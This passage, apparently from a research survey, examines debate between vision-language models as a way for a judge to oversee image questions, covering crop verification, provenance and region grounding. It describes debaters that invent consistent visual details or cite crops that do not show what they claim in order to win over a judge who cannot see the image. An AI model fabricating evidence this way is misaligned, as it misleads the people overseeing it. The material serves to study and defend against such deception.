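The other detail matters when both debaters may defend the same label. Under one scoring rule, the second debater could match the first debater's label before revealing anything. Neither then had any reason to show informative cells, and a judge who saw only the cells was right about 58% of the time, roughly as often as with random cells. The post's remedy is to let the second debater name its label after all the cells are visible. This loses some of the benefit of early commitment, but it did not lower accuracy when the judge could see the labels.

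### One pixel and a conversation

The cat-and-dog game described earlier adds language and cuts the evidence to one pixel per debater. A debater who hears a false claim about a pixel and doesn't reveal that pixel concedes the point, so the debaters argue until the liar runs out of plausible explanations and they disagree about a pixel's colour.

Irving and colleagues suggest assigning the sides at random, because two people who are free to choose might both tell the truth. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, since people find it hard to make up a detailed lie. A vision-language model can write a page of consistent detail in seconds, so the games may make lying look harder than it would be for a model, although a model still can't change the pixels.

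The one-pixel limit also has a weakness. If debater B reveals a pixel and it is the colour debater A said, B can't reveal another, so A can misdescribe the other pixels more safely. One solution would be to let debaters reveal as many pixels as they like but penalise them for each failed challenge.

The debaters also have to agree on which pixel they mean. People can click on it, but vision-language models give only approximate coordinates. In the street photo, a debater could truthfully say that the lamp is red but name a point a few pixels off and reveal the black housing. Revealing a small patch instead of a single pixel would make small errors matter less and show the judge enough of the surroundings to see that the debater had missed.

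### Words only

The judge can also see none of the image. Adhikari and Lapata tested this using four open vision-language models as debaters, each with about 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. The judge was a text-only model derived from Qwen and trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With 32 billion parameters, it was more than four times the size of each debater and may well have been better at reasoning.

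The questions came from three collections. MME has yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, MathVista has mathematics problems with figures, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. For each pair of models, Adhikari and Lapata kept only the questions that the models answered differently. This produced about 8,700 debates, nearly half of them on MME. Each model described the image and then defended its answer over two rounds. The judge read the descriptions and arguments and gave a verdict. On multiple-choice questions, it could choose an answer that neither model had defended.

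The table shows how often each model was right on its own on these disputed questions, and how often the judge was right after hearing from that model in a consultancy or a debate.

| Debater | Model alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

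With debate, the judge was right 60.5% of the time. A judge who picked one of the two debaters at random would have been right roughly 42% of the time, the average of the figures for the models alone. A fairer comparison is with always trusting the strongest model, which would have been right 55.0% of the time, 5.5 points less than debate. Adhikari and Lapata found that results got worse under both methods when one model was much better than its opponent, as Qwen2.5-VL was against Molmo-7B-O on MME.

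The table has no figure for the judge answering alone, so it is hard to tell how much the debates contributed. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin someone can make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A model that has memorized the formula of saccharin (C₇H₅NO₃S) can work out, without an image or a debate, that the oxygen runs out after four molecules. Adhikari and Lapata report that the judge added significant value on MMMU, where all four debaters were weak, but some of that value may have come from the judge's own knowledge of chemistry.

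They also compared how often each model won with how often it was right, and called a model "deceptive" if it won more often than it was right, regardless of what it perceived or intended. In debates the two rates were roughly in line, except that LLaVA-OneVision won fewer debates on the datasets where it was more accurate. In consultancies every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right. Having an opponent therefore made it harder to win with a wrong answer, even when the judge saw none of the image.

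### What a blind judge rewards

A blind judge has to decide without seeing the image. Adhikari and Lapata instructed theirs to list each debater's premises, meaning the observations its argument rests on, and score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. The judge keeps only the premises that score 3 on all of these, then checks whether they agree with the debater's own description of the image.

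The relevance criterion poses little problem. Acceptability means that a premise makes sense "based on common sense" and doesn't contradict the debater's other premises. This criterion favours expected claims over unusual ones, so with the boy's sum, a debater who says the boy wrote the correct answer may sound more believable than one who reports that he wrote 110.

Credibility is the more serious problem, because a premise scores well on it by giving as much detail as possible. Suppose that in the debate about the street photo, A says, "The top lamp is red." B says, "The bottom lamp is a bright, round green, and the wet bonnet of the silver car beneath it reflects the light." Both statements are relevant and plausible, but B's has more detail and can score 3 for credibility, while A's may score 2 and drop out. B could easily have made up the car, its wet bonnet and the reflection, and a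 judge who can't see the photo can't check any of them.

The judge's instructions also state that "debaters can only include premises that they observe from the image." The debaters' instructions did ask them to argue from observations, but nothing enforced this, so a judge who takes the rule as a guarantee will trust the debaters too much.

Comparing a debater's premises with its own description of the image catches careless errors. In one debate about cars and minivans, the judge marked a debater down because its description mentioned only clouds and sky. But the same model writes both texts, so a model that fabricates consistently will pass. The check would be stronger if the model had to describe the image before it was given the question or the answer to defend.

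A blind judge can notice that something is wrong in a debate and still be unable to tell which answer is right. In one debate, the question compared New Jersey with Georgia on a map of hospital beds in the United States that used darker shades for higher numbers. In the first round, one Molmo model said that Georgia was darker and the other said that New Jersey was. In the second round, each reversed its claim about the shading but kept its answer. A careful judge could conclude from this that neither debater was reliable, but not which state was darker. Seeing one pixel from each state would have been enough to answer the question.

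Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that hallucinates descriptions can "lead the judge to false conclusions", and they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image in future.

They also used the debates as training material. A text-only model turned the judge's reasoning into explanations written "as if you can see the image", and vision-language models were then trained on them. These models generally improved on questions from a collection left out of training. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had taken no part in the debates, went from 56.0% to 62.3% overall, and Qwen2.5-VL went from 73.0% to 77.2%. Explanations from consultancies lowered LLaVA-1.5 to 50.4%, so the debates did contain something useful. But the explanations describe the image as if the writer had seen it, when the text-only model had only read about it. Training on them might help models answer more questions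 correctly and also make them better at describing things they haven't seen.

Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, extended the approach to six tasks that covered several languages as well as images. Again, two expert models defended only answers they believed, and a blind judge picked the winner, but with a more structured method of weighing arguments. This setup consistently outperformed a single expert, so the basic finding is less likely to be specific to the three collections that Adhikari and Lapata chose. Ranaldi and Ranaldi object that debate "provides little verifiable evidence for its final judgments". The objection is fair, but even with a better method of weighing arguments, a blind judge can't check whether their visual premises are true.

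### The whole image

Kenton and colleagues showed the judge the whole image as well as the debate transcript. They sampled 128 questions from MMMU and kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, the consultant and the judge, because it was the only model in their study that could accept images as input. In each debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

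The judge did significantly worse after a consultancy than after a debate, but debate was not significantly different from letting the judge answer alone (p = 0.11). If debate and answering alone were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove there was none. With 128 questions, an accuracy of around 70% is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

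The consultancy result is less impressive than it looks because consultancy is generally a weak baseline, and here the judge would have done better by ignoring the consultant and looking at the image.

Using the same model as judge and debaters limits what the experiment can show. When one debater could choose which answer to defend, it chose the one the model gave when asked directly, which was right on 71% of the image questions. The judge would presumably have been right about as often by itself. The debaters were no better than the judge at reading images, and they had no extra knowledge or private source. They could help only by pointing out something the judge had overlooked, and if all three copies misread a figure in the same way, the debate could not correct the mistake.

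Kenton and colleagues say that using the same model as debater and judge reveals little about scalable oversight. The experiment is also from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. A more informative version would pair strong debaters with a weaker judge that can see the image, and compare the judge's answers after a debate with its answers alone.

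Newer experiments with text have this kind of gap. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add mathematics to their earlier tests on code and logic, and report that debate improves on consultancy when the judge is above a certain capability level. The successful pairings include Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. If images work the same way, a judge that sees the image would need good enough vision to make out what a debater describes. A judge that can't distinguish the three lamps even after a debater has told it where to look gains nothing from the photo.

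*WISE* (2025) describes a cooperative form of debate for visual problems. Some models propose solutions, and others check them, give feedback and assign weights, which a statistical method then uses to combine the answers. On visual puzzles and questions about charts, this was 2–7% more accurate than earlier systems in which several models discuss a problem. This result suggests that models can benefit from checking each other's answers to questions about images. But no model here gains by defending a false answer, so the result can't show whether a judge who sees the image would resist a model that did.

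### What speaks for each choice

Showing the judge pieces of the image is most useful when a dispute is about a small detail, such as the colour of a lamp, a digit on a sign or the shade of a state on a map. The judge gets evidence that no debater can alter, even if the full image is too large to inspect. The MNIST result supports this, though an opponent may add less once the judge understands how the pieces were chosen. Pieces are less suitable when the answer depends on the whole scene. For example, a judge can't count the people in a crowd from four crops. A judge who sees only what the debaters select will also miss anything that neither of them wants to show.

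Text-only debates cost little to run and can use strong text-only judges. They may also be the only option when the judge must not see the image, for example because it shows a patient's face. In the experiments so far, a blind judge has done better with two disagreeing models than with one, but the debaters were always defending answers they believed. Until someone tests blind judges against models that have to defend false answers, a text-only debate is a poor way to settle a perceptual claim that matters. It is more useful as a comparison, because running the same questions with and without crops would show how much the crops contribute.

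Showing the judge the whole image protects best against omissions and against mistakes that both debaters share. It makes most sense when the judge is a person and the image is an ordinary photo, since people still see some things much better than models do, such as the illusions that Hou and colleagues tested. The debaters can then tell the judge where to look. The case for showing the whole image is weaker when the judge is a model, particularly if it is the same model as the debaters. Whoever runs such a debate should have the judge answer alone before it starts, because otherwise they can't tell whether the debate improved the verdict.

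These choices can also be combined to give the judge some context without requiring it to inspect every pixel. For the street photo, the judge could see the whole scene at low resolution, to check where the signal is and which road it faces, and the debaters could reveal a few small areas at full resolution. The low-resolution view would make it harder to pass off a tail light as the signal, and the full-resolution areas would show which lamp is lit. The experiments above did not test this combination.

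## Proving that a piece of evidence comes from the image

Debaters in text debates can already prove where their evidence comes from by using the quotation tool from Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments. A debater put tags around each passage it quoted. The tool then removed punctuation from the passage and the story, put both in lower case, and searched the story for an exact match. Khan and colleagues instructed judges to trust only verified quotations.

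Model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without debaters and 76% after a debate, while people answered 60% and 88%. To see how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and let the debaters show only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge did best with only quotations and worst with only arguments, which made it easier for a debater with the wrong answer to lie. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a debate more natural to read that way. A debate that used only image crops might not work as well, since a sentence from a story is easier to understand on its own than a patch of pixels.

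Human judges gave the wrong verdict in 12% of debates. In 67% of those, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that clearly proved the answer or repeating one the judge had already seen. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. (One debate could have both problems.) Debates about images will probably have the same problems, even when every crop is verified as genuine. An honest debater can pick an unhelpful crop, and no small crop can show that there is no cyclist anywhere in the street photo.

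Labels also don't fully protect the judge. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even after being told not to. Keeping unverified evidence away from the judge is safer, and this is easier with images than with text.

### From a quotation to a crop

The quotation tool checks a passage that the debater has written out. With a crop tool, the debater only needs to send coordinates. The debate system cuts the pixels out of the original file, so the debater can't alter them.

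Proving that evidence comes from the image requires everyone to agree on which file is the original. Before the debate, the system computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte is altered. C2PA, an industry coalition that publishes a standard for recording the history of media files, uses common hashes such as SHA2-256, which produces a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. If both debaters and the judge receive the fingerprint at the start, nobody can swap the photo later without detection. Saving the photo again as a JPEG will normally change the fingerprint even if the two versions look identical, so the system has to keep the original file.

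The coordinates need a fixed meaning too. IIIF's *Image API 3.0*, a standard that museums and libraries use to deliver parts of large images, describes a region by four numbers: the distance of its top left corner from the image's left edge and top edge, then its width and height. These can be pixels or percentages, but whole pixels are safer because the standard lets each server decide how to round. If a region extends past the edge of the image, the server returns only the part that exists. In one of the standard's examples, a request for 200 by 200 pixels returns 175 by 185. A debate system should therefore record both the region the debater requested and the region the system cut.

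The system also needs a list of permitted operations, all deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Their order must be fixed too, because rotating an image and then cropping it gives a different result from cropping it first. IIIF fixes the order as region, size, rotation, colour and file format, but it lets whoever runs the server choose the methods of rotation, colour management and compression. It also allows changes that would be dangerous in a debate, such as mirroring a left-turn arrow so that it points right, stretching a circle into an oval, or removing the colour from a traffic lamp. For most disputes, three operations would be enough: cropping the image, repeating each pixel to enlarge the crop by a whole-number factor, and saving the result in a lossless format such as PNG.

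A fault in office scanners shows why the operations have to be lossless as well as deterministic. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, a report first published in 2013, describes machines that changed digits in the scanned image itself, even with text recognition switched off. In a table of costs, a 65 became an 85. On a building plan, a room of about 22 square metres was next to a much larger one labelled 14. To save space, the software stored one of several similar small patches and reused it in place of the others, so the false digits were sharp. One of the machines made the same errors each time it scanned the plan, so repeating the scan would not have exposed them. Any tool that enlarges a photo by predicting the missing detail has the same problem, because a debater could use it to produce a clear number plate that the camera never recorded.

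Finally, the judge needs to know where the crop came from. The system can provide a small version of the whole photo with the crop outlined. If the judge must not see the photo, the system can draw the outline on a blank rectangle, as in the cat-and-dog game. The judge then knows the crop's position but can't see the surroundings that might show that the crop contains a tail light.

### One complete record

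Suppose the street photo measures 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. Debater A received it at 2,576 by 1,449 and wants to show the judge the traffic signal. In the version it received, A asks for the box that runs from (1,610, 483) to (1,642, 547). The system multiplies each coordinate by 3,840 ÷ 2,576, or about 1.49, and rounds outwards to whole pixels. If it skipped this conversion, it would cut a genuine piece of the wrong part of the street. (Whether A can place a box accurately in the first place is a separate problem.)

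The fingerprints in this imagined record are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Debater A, round 1, crop 4 |
| Original file | 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, SHA-256 fingerprint 7c1e…b09d |
| Box requested | (1,610, 483) to (1,642, 547) at 2,576 × 1,449 |
| Box cut | Left 2,400, top 720, width 48, height 96 |
| Operations | Crop, then enlarge 8 times by repeating pixels |
| Result | PNG of 384 × 768 pixels, fingerprint of the pixel values e52a…4f37 |
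| Thumbnail | 480 × 270 pixels, with a 6 × 12 box at (300, 90) |
| Claim | "The top lamp is lit and it is red" (A's words, unverified) |

The crop contains 4,608 of the photo's 8.3 million pixels, or one in 1,800. Enlarging it adds no detail, but it widens a lamp from 20 pixels to 160. This helps a model judge that processes images in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, because the lamp now covers several blocks instead of part of one. In the thumbnail, the lamp is two or three pixels across, which may be too small to settle its colour, but the judge can see that the box is on a pole above the road and not on the back of a car.

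Anyone with the original file can check the record by computing the file's fingerprint, cutting and enlarging the same box, and comparing the result with the crop's fingerprint. The crop's fingerprint should cover the pixel values, not the PNG file, because two programs can store identical pixels as different files. Programs can also differ slightly in how they turn a JPEG into pixels, so the record should name the software, or the system should decode the photo once and take every crop from that copy.

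The last row of the table needs to look different from the others on the judge's screen. The system guarantees where the pixels came from, but the claim is only A's opinion of them. If a single tick appeared next to the crop and the claim, a judge might easily take it as approval of both.

### Proving a crop without the original

A blind judge doesn't have the photo, so they can't repeat the crop to check it. Unless the crop comes with a proof that it was cut from the photo, they have to trust the debate system or someone who checks the crop for them.

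An ordinary digital signature won't provide this, because it covers the whole file and cropping breaks it. Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, designed a signature that survives cropping but no other change. The signer, which could be the camera, divides the photo into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and signs each block together with its position:

S_ij = k · H(i | j | x_ij)

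Here x_ij is the content of the block in row i and column j, H is a function that turns the position and content into a point on an elliptic curve, and k is a secret key made for this one photo. To crop the photo, anyone can add up the signatures of the blocks they keep:

signature of the crop = sum of S_ij over the blocks in the crop

This doesn't require the secret key, so the person who crops the photo doesn't have to be trustworthy. The judge's software checks the sum using a matching public key, which the signer signed along with the dimensions of the full photo. The check fails if someone changes a pixel or moves a block. It also fails if they insert a block from another photo, because every photo has its own key.

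Debater A's box lines up with the blocks and covers 72 of the photo's 129,600. A box that didn't line up would have to grow by a few pixels. The crop's signature would be the same size even if the crop covered every block. Enlarging the crop breaks the signature, so the judge's software has to check the crop first. The prototype has about 80 bits of security, which is less than is sensible for serious use, and a stronger version would need larger signatures.

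*ZK-IMG* (2022) takes a more flexible approach. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that an edited image comes from a photo taken by an attested camera. The original photo stays hidden, which would suit a debate about a medical photo that shows the patient's face. Perazzo and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs can cover scaling and blurring as well as cropping, but say the proofs are large and slow to verify.

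Most experiments need neither method. If one research team runs the debaters, the judge and the crop tool, a record that others can check later is probably enough.

### Words and numbers inside the image

When the dispute is about a road sign or a receipt, using the quotation tool again would only show that the debater agrees with another model. The system would run a text-recognition model on the image and compare its output with the debater's quote, but that model may have misread the image too.

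A model that reads text from an image may correct the text instead of copying it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) argues that the knowledge of language that makes vision-language models good readers may also lead them to rewrite imperfect text silently, and that the usual benchmarks are not designed to detect this. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests for it by altering Greek text before turning it into an image, so that a model is right only if it reproduces the altered spelling. In *LinguDistill* (2026), a model trained to recover its language skills failed on 11 of 50 items of text that wasn't made of real words, compared with four for a model with weaker expectations about language. The first model also dropped decimals, turning 5.04 into 5 and 25.9 into 25.

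If a text-recognition model reads the boy's sum as 114 instead of 110, as most of the models that Ma and colleagues tested did, the tool will mark the false quotation as verified and the true one as unverified. This is worse than having no tool, because it gives the judge a reason to distrust the debater who quoted the sum correctly. A label such as "matches machine reading" would be more accurate than "verified", and the judge should see the enlarged handwriting next to it.

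The tool should check where a quotation appears as well as its wording. When asked for the date on a receipt, the model in *LinguDistill* sometimes gave the shop's opening hours, which were printed there. If the tool searched the whole receipt, it would find those hours and approve the quotation. A debater could exploit this by presenting the price of one item as the total. The tool should therefore compare a quotation only with the text inside the box that the debater cites, and the judge should be able to see whether the word "total" is next to the price.

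It is also risky to allow small errors. A common score for text answers, which *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) sets out, counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other:

score = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer string)

The score falls to zero if at least half the characters would have to change for the strings to match. The strings "1,250" and "1,260" differ in one character out of five, so they score 0.8. That would be reasonable for a long name with one wrong letter, but the difference between these two numbers could decide the debate.

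Comparing the values instead of the characters doesn't help if the tolerance is too wide. The usual rule for questions about charts accepts any number within 5% of the right one, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still uses it. Under this rule, 1,260 passes when the right answer is 1,250, and any year from 1925 to 2127 passes when the right answer is 2026. *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years but keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers. These rules are meant for scoring models over many questions, where a slightly inaccurate reading may not matter much. In a debate, the two sides may disagree about that small difference.

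Requiring identical strings causes the opposite problem. *ANLS* (2024) gives an example in which 0.2 and 0.199999999 score zero because the software compares them as text. The same comparison would treat "1250" and "1,250" as different. The method Khan and colleagues used for stories is no better for numbers, because it removes punctuation and so turns both 12.50 and 1,250 into 1250.

The tool should instead work out which number each string represents, using the document's conventions for commas and decimal points, and require the numbers to be equal. If a chart has no printed values, debaters can only estimate the height of a bar, so whoever runs the debate can set a tolerance in advance. If both answers fall within it, the chart can't settle the dispute.

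### Tying each claim to a piece of evidence

A debate may produce dozens of crops and readings, and a debater can easily cite the wrong one. An evidence ledger, a numbered log of everything the tools have returned, makes citations easier to check.

*LEDGERMIND* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that answer questions about images in several steps. The system converts every tool output into a standard ledger entry, and the agent's later claims may cite only entries that are still active. The system then compares the names and numbers in each claim with those in the entry it cites. When the agent repairs a failed claim, it can't introduce anything that no tool has produced. This rule is meant to stop the agent from replacing one unsupported statement with another. The system improved the accuracy of the answers and the faithfulness of the steps on several benchmarks.

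One of the failures it targets is Phantom Grounding, in which a claim has a citation but mentions something that doesn't exist. In the street debate, B might write "a cyclist is waiting at the line" and cite a real crop of the line that contains no cyclist. The citation makes the claim look supported. A program can confirm that the crop exists and that B cited the right number, but checking whether the crop shows a cyclist requires another model, which may also be wrong.

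A debate ledger should keep pixels separate from interpretations. Anyone with the file can check that crop 4 came from a particular box. A log entry saying that the detector found a traffic light in crop 4 proves only that the detector returned that label, and the object may still be a tail light. If debaters could cite both kinds of entry in the same way, a detector's mistake would look as reliable as the pixels.

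*Omni-Decision* (2026) adds a ledger that lists the questions that still need evidence and records contradictions between observations. The agent can't answer until it has resolved them. A debate system could do the same if A's crop seems to show a red lamp and B's crop of the same signal seems to show a green one, flagging the conflict before the judge decides. It could also list as open any perceptual claim that neither side has supported with a crop. *LEDGER* (2026) is for people who review an agent's work afterwards, and turns the session into a graph that links claims to the work, files and checks behind them. Such a graph would help someone find the relevant crop in a long debate, but they would still have to look at it.

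Requiring a citation for every claim may hurt honest debaters. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* tested models that had to support their reasoning about video, audio and other material with precise citations. Even strong models often made up citations despite reasoning correctly, and forcing them to follow a structured format often made their answers less accurate. An honest debater could lose because it attached the wrong crop to a true claim. It seems sensible to require citations only for perceptual claims that the opponent disputes, and to let a debater correct a bad citation once without penalty.

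### Whether the photo itself is genuine

The methods described so far show only that a crop comes from a particular file, not that the file accurately records a real street. An AI-generated photo has a hash like any other file, and the system will cut valid crops from it.

Signed provenance records are an attempt to fill this gap. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record called a Content Credential to the file. It can describe when and where someone made the image, what they changed, and whether they used AI. The record also contains a hash of the content, and the device or program signs the whole record, so later changes to the image or the record should be detectable. This extends the evidence from the start of the debate back towards when someone took the photo.

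The signature doesn't make the statements in the record true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a record that attributes an image to a human can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated every pixel. C2PA itself says that provenance alone can't establish whether content is true.

The signatures also have problems. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, conclude that the standard doesn't yet achieve its own security goals and that people shouldn't rely on it for legal evidence or journalism. In one of their examples, someone had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one approved checking program still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.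 Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google phone, and a checker displayed the false location without a warning. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

Many photos will have no credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), credentials are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says that missing credentials leave an image's origin unresolved, so a debater shouldn't be able to argue that a photo is fake just because it has none. Crops made by the debate system will also lose the original's credentials unless the system signs new ones, so the system should check the original file before the debate and log the result and the name of the checking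 program.

If the debate is only about what the photo shows, the hash of the file is enough, even if the photo is a fake. But when debaters argue about whether the light was red when a car crossed the line at 6 p.m., they may agree on every pixel and still dispute when the photo was taken. A signed timestamp would be useful evidence, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker could replace one without detection, so the judge would want further support, such as a second camera.

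## Pointing to the region that supports a claim

A genuine crop helps the judge only if the debater asked for the right part of the photo. Debaters therefore need to be good at region grounding, which means matching a statement to the part of the image it is about.

### Points, boxes and masks

A debater can mark a region with a point, a box or a mask. A point is a pair of coordinates, such as the centre of the lit lamp. A box is a rectangle defined by four numbers. A mask covers exactly an object's pixels, so it can follow the round edge of a lamp or the frame of a bicycle.

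A point is enough to identify the object a claim is about, and it doesn't have to be exact. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a point as correct if it falls anywhere inside the object's mask. A box also shows how far the object extends, and a crop tool can use it directly. But a box around a slanting cable is mostly background and may contain other cables.

A mask takes too many numbers for a language model to write out easily, so a debater can write a box instead and have a separate program compute the mask from it. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) did this in one of its tests, passing boxes from Gemini 4 Carbon to the segmentation model SAM 3. If a debate uses masks made this way, the record should name the program, because the object's outline came from it rather than from a debater.

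### Turning written coordinates into pixels

A vision-language model writes coordinates as part of its text. Some models write them as ordinary numbers, while Yu and colleagues' model uses 1,000 special tokens, numbered 0 to 999, so consecutive tokens mark positions about a thousandth of the image's width or height apart.

Models give box coordinates in different formats, and a mix-up may go unnoticed. The prompts in *DocAttriBench* (2026), a test of whether models can locate the source of an answer in a document, ask for the top left and bottom right corners of a box. *DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual evidence in diagrams, asks for the top left corner followed by the width and height. The numbers 300, 240, 400, 250 describe a strip 100 pixels wide and 10 high in the first format, and a box 400 wide and 250 high in the second. Some models also put the vertical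 coordinate first.

Suppose debater A uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, and marks the traffic signal with corners at (625, 333) and (638, 378). The street photo is 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, so the system calculates:

- left edge: 625 ÷ 1,000 × 3,840 = 2,400
- right edge: 638 ÷ 1,000 × 3,840 = 2,449.9
- top edge: 333 ÷ 1,000 × 2,160 = 719.3
- bottom edge: 378 ÷ 1,000 × 2,160 = 816.5

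Rounding outwards gives a box from (2,400, 719) to (2,450, 817). This is almost the same crop as in the record above, where A gave pixel positions in the shrunken photo. The system can convert relative coordinates without information about how much the photo shrank, as long as its proportions stayed the same and nobody added a border to make it square.

The scale limits precision, though. Each step covers 3.8 pixels of this photo's width, so a lamp 20 pixels wide spans only about five steps. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026) found that the GPT and Gemini models it tested could identify objects but drew poor boxes around them, and that they rounded relative coordinates to the nearest ten. On a scale of 1,000, steps of ten would be 38 pixels wide here, almost twice the width of the lamp.

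Errors can also be systematic. In Hodan and colleagues' tests, boxes from Qwen3.5 were consistently too far to the right, by about 4% of the image width, and the researchers could not find a cause in their own software. In the street photo, that shift would be about 150 pixels. Correcting it raised the model's score only from 3.8% to 8.6%, so most of the model's errors had some other cause. Whoever runs a debate can catch such errors beforehand by asking each debater to box a few coloured squares at known positions in a test image.

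For documents, quoting the supporting text may work better than giving coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had models quote the text and used a program to retrieve the matching region. The share of the evidence that the models found rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%, while the quality of their answers hardly changed. A debater could likewise quote the words on a road sign and let the system find them, but it can't do this for objects without text, such as a lamp.

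### Measuring how well two boxes match

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, or IoU. It compares the debater's box with a reference box that a person has drawn or checked:

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't touch score 0. Many tests count a box as correct if it scores at least 0.5.

The same small error in a box's position lowers the IoU far more for a small object. Suppose a debater's box is the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right and 5 pixels too low. If the object is a square 200 pixels across, the debater's box and the correct box share 195 × 195 = 38,025 pixels and together cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 38,025 = 41,975, so the IoU is about 0.91. If the object is a lamp 20 pixels across, the boxes share only 15 × 15 = 225 of the 575 pixels they cover, and the IoU is about 0.39.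 A shift of less than 4 pixels in each direction is enough to take the lamp's IoU below 0.5, while the large square's IoU is still above 0.5 after a shift of 36.

A box with a low IoU can still be useful to the judge. The misplaced box contains more than half of the lamp, which is probably enough to see its colour. The 48-by-96-pixel crop of the whole signal contains all of the lamp, but its IoU with the lamp is only 0.09 because the lamp fills a small part of the crop. That crop is better evidence than a tight box because it shows all three lamps. For small details, it makes sense to add a generous margin before cropping, and to check what share of the object falls inside the crop instead of relying on IoU.

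A perfect IoU shows only that the box is on the object the debater named. The judge also needs to know whether the box contains all the evidence required to check the claim, and whether the debater's answer depended on that part of the image at all. A model can produce an answer first and then find a region that fits it.

### How accurately current models point

Hodan and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,400 images of household and industrial objects. Each model received a description such as "the biggest mug" and had to draw a box around every object that fitted it. The researchers scored the boxes by average precision, which rewards a model for finding the right objects without adding wrong ones, and averaged the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table shows the results for three leading models, with separate figures for objects that fill less than 1% of the image and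 those that fill more than 5%.

| Model | All objects | Under 1% of image | Over 5% of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.6% | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.0% | 65.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 60.6% | 72.4% |

These models usually find the right object and lose most of their points at the stricter IoU thresholds. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.1% at a threshold of 0.5, and each of the three models completely missed only 1–2% of the objects. Progress has been so fast that results for models from early 2026 are a poor guide to what debaters can do now. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.3% on the same test, and GPT-5.4 scored 4.6%.

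The test probably makes pointing at a distant traffic lamp look easier than it is. In the street photo, a square covering 1% of the image is 288 pixels across. The whole signal takes up less than 0.1% of the image, and the lamp takes up far less.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that boxes are harder to draw around very small objects. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.8% for boxes around common objects and 37.1% on drone images full of tiny ones. Its scores for points were 82.2% and 65.6%, a smaller drop, though the scoring rules for boxes and points differ. A debater could therefore mark a small detail with a point and let the system cut a fixed-size square around it. A square 96 pixels across would contain the whole lamp even if the point were 38 pixels off in each direction.

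Yu and colleagues' own model has only about 4 billion parameters, but one version averaged 72.4% over 30 tests of pointing and box-drawing, against 71.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A debate system could run a small specialist model like this as a neutral check on where the debaters are pointing. However, if the model finds no cyclist, there could still be one. When they built their training data, Yu and colleagues did not accept an empty result by itself as proof that an object was absent.

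### Whether the region contains enough evidence

A region is sufficient if someone who saw only that region could check the claim. Often a single box around the object isn't enough:

| Claim | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|
| The lit lamp is red | The lamp |
| The top lamp is the one that is lit | All three lamps |
| This is the nearest traffic light | Every signal that might be nearer |
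| The cyclist is to the left of the silver car | The cyclist and the car |
| Georgia has more hospital beds than New Jersey | Both states and the map's colour key |
| There is no cyclist | The whole photo |

Iyengar and colleagues tested whether models can find complete sets of evidence like these. They took questions about charts, maps, circuit diagrams, infographics and scientific diagrams from six existing collections. Annotators marked the smallest set of regions needed to verify each answer, including any labels, axes, colour keys or connecting lines. The full collection has 11,664 questions, and people checked the evidence for the 2,445 in the test set.

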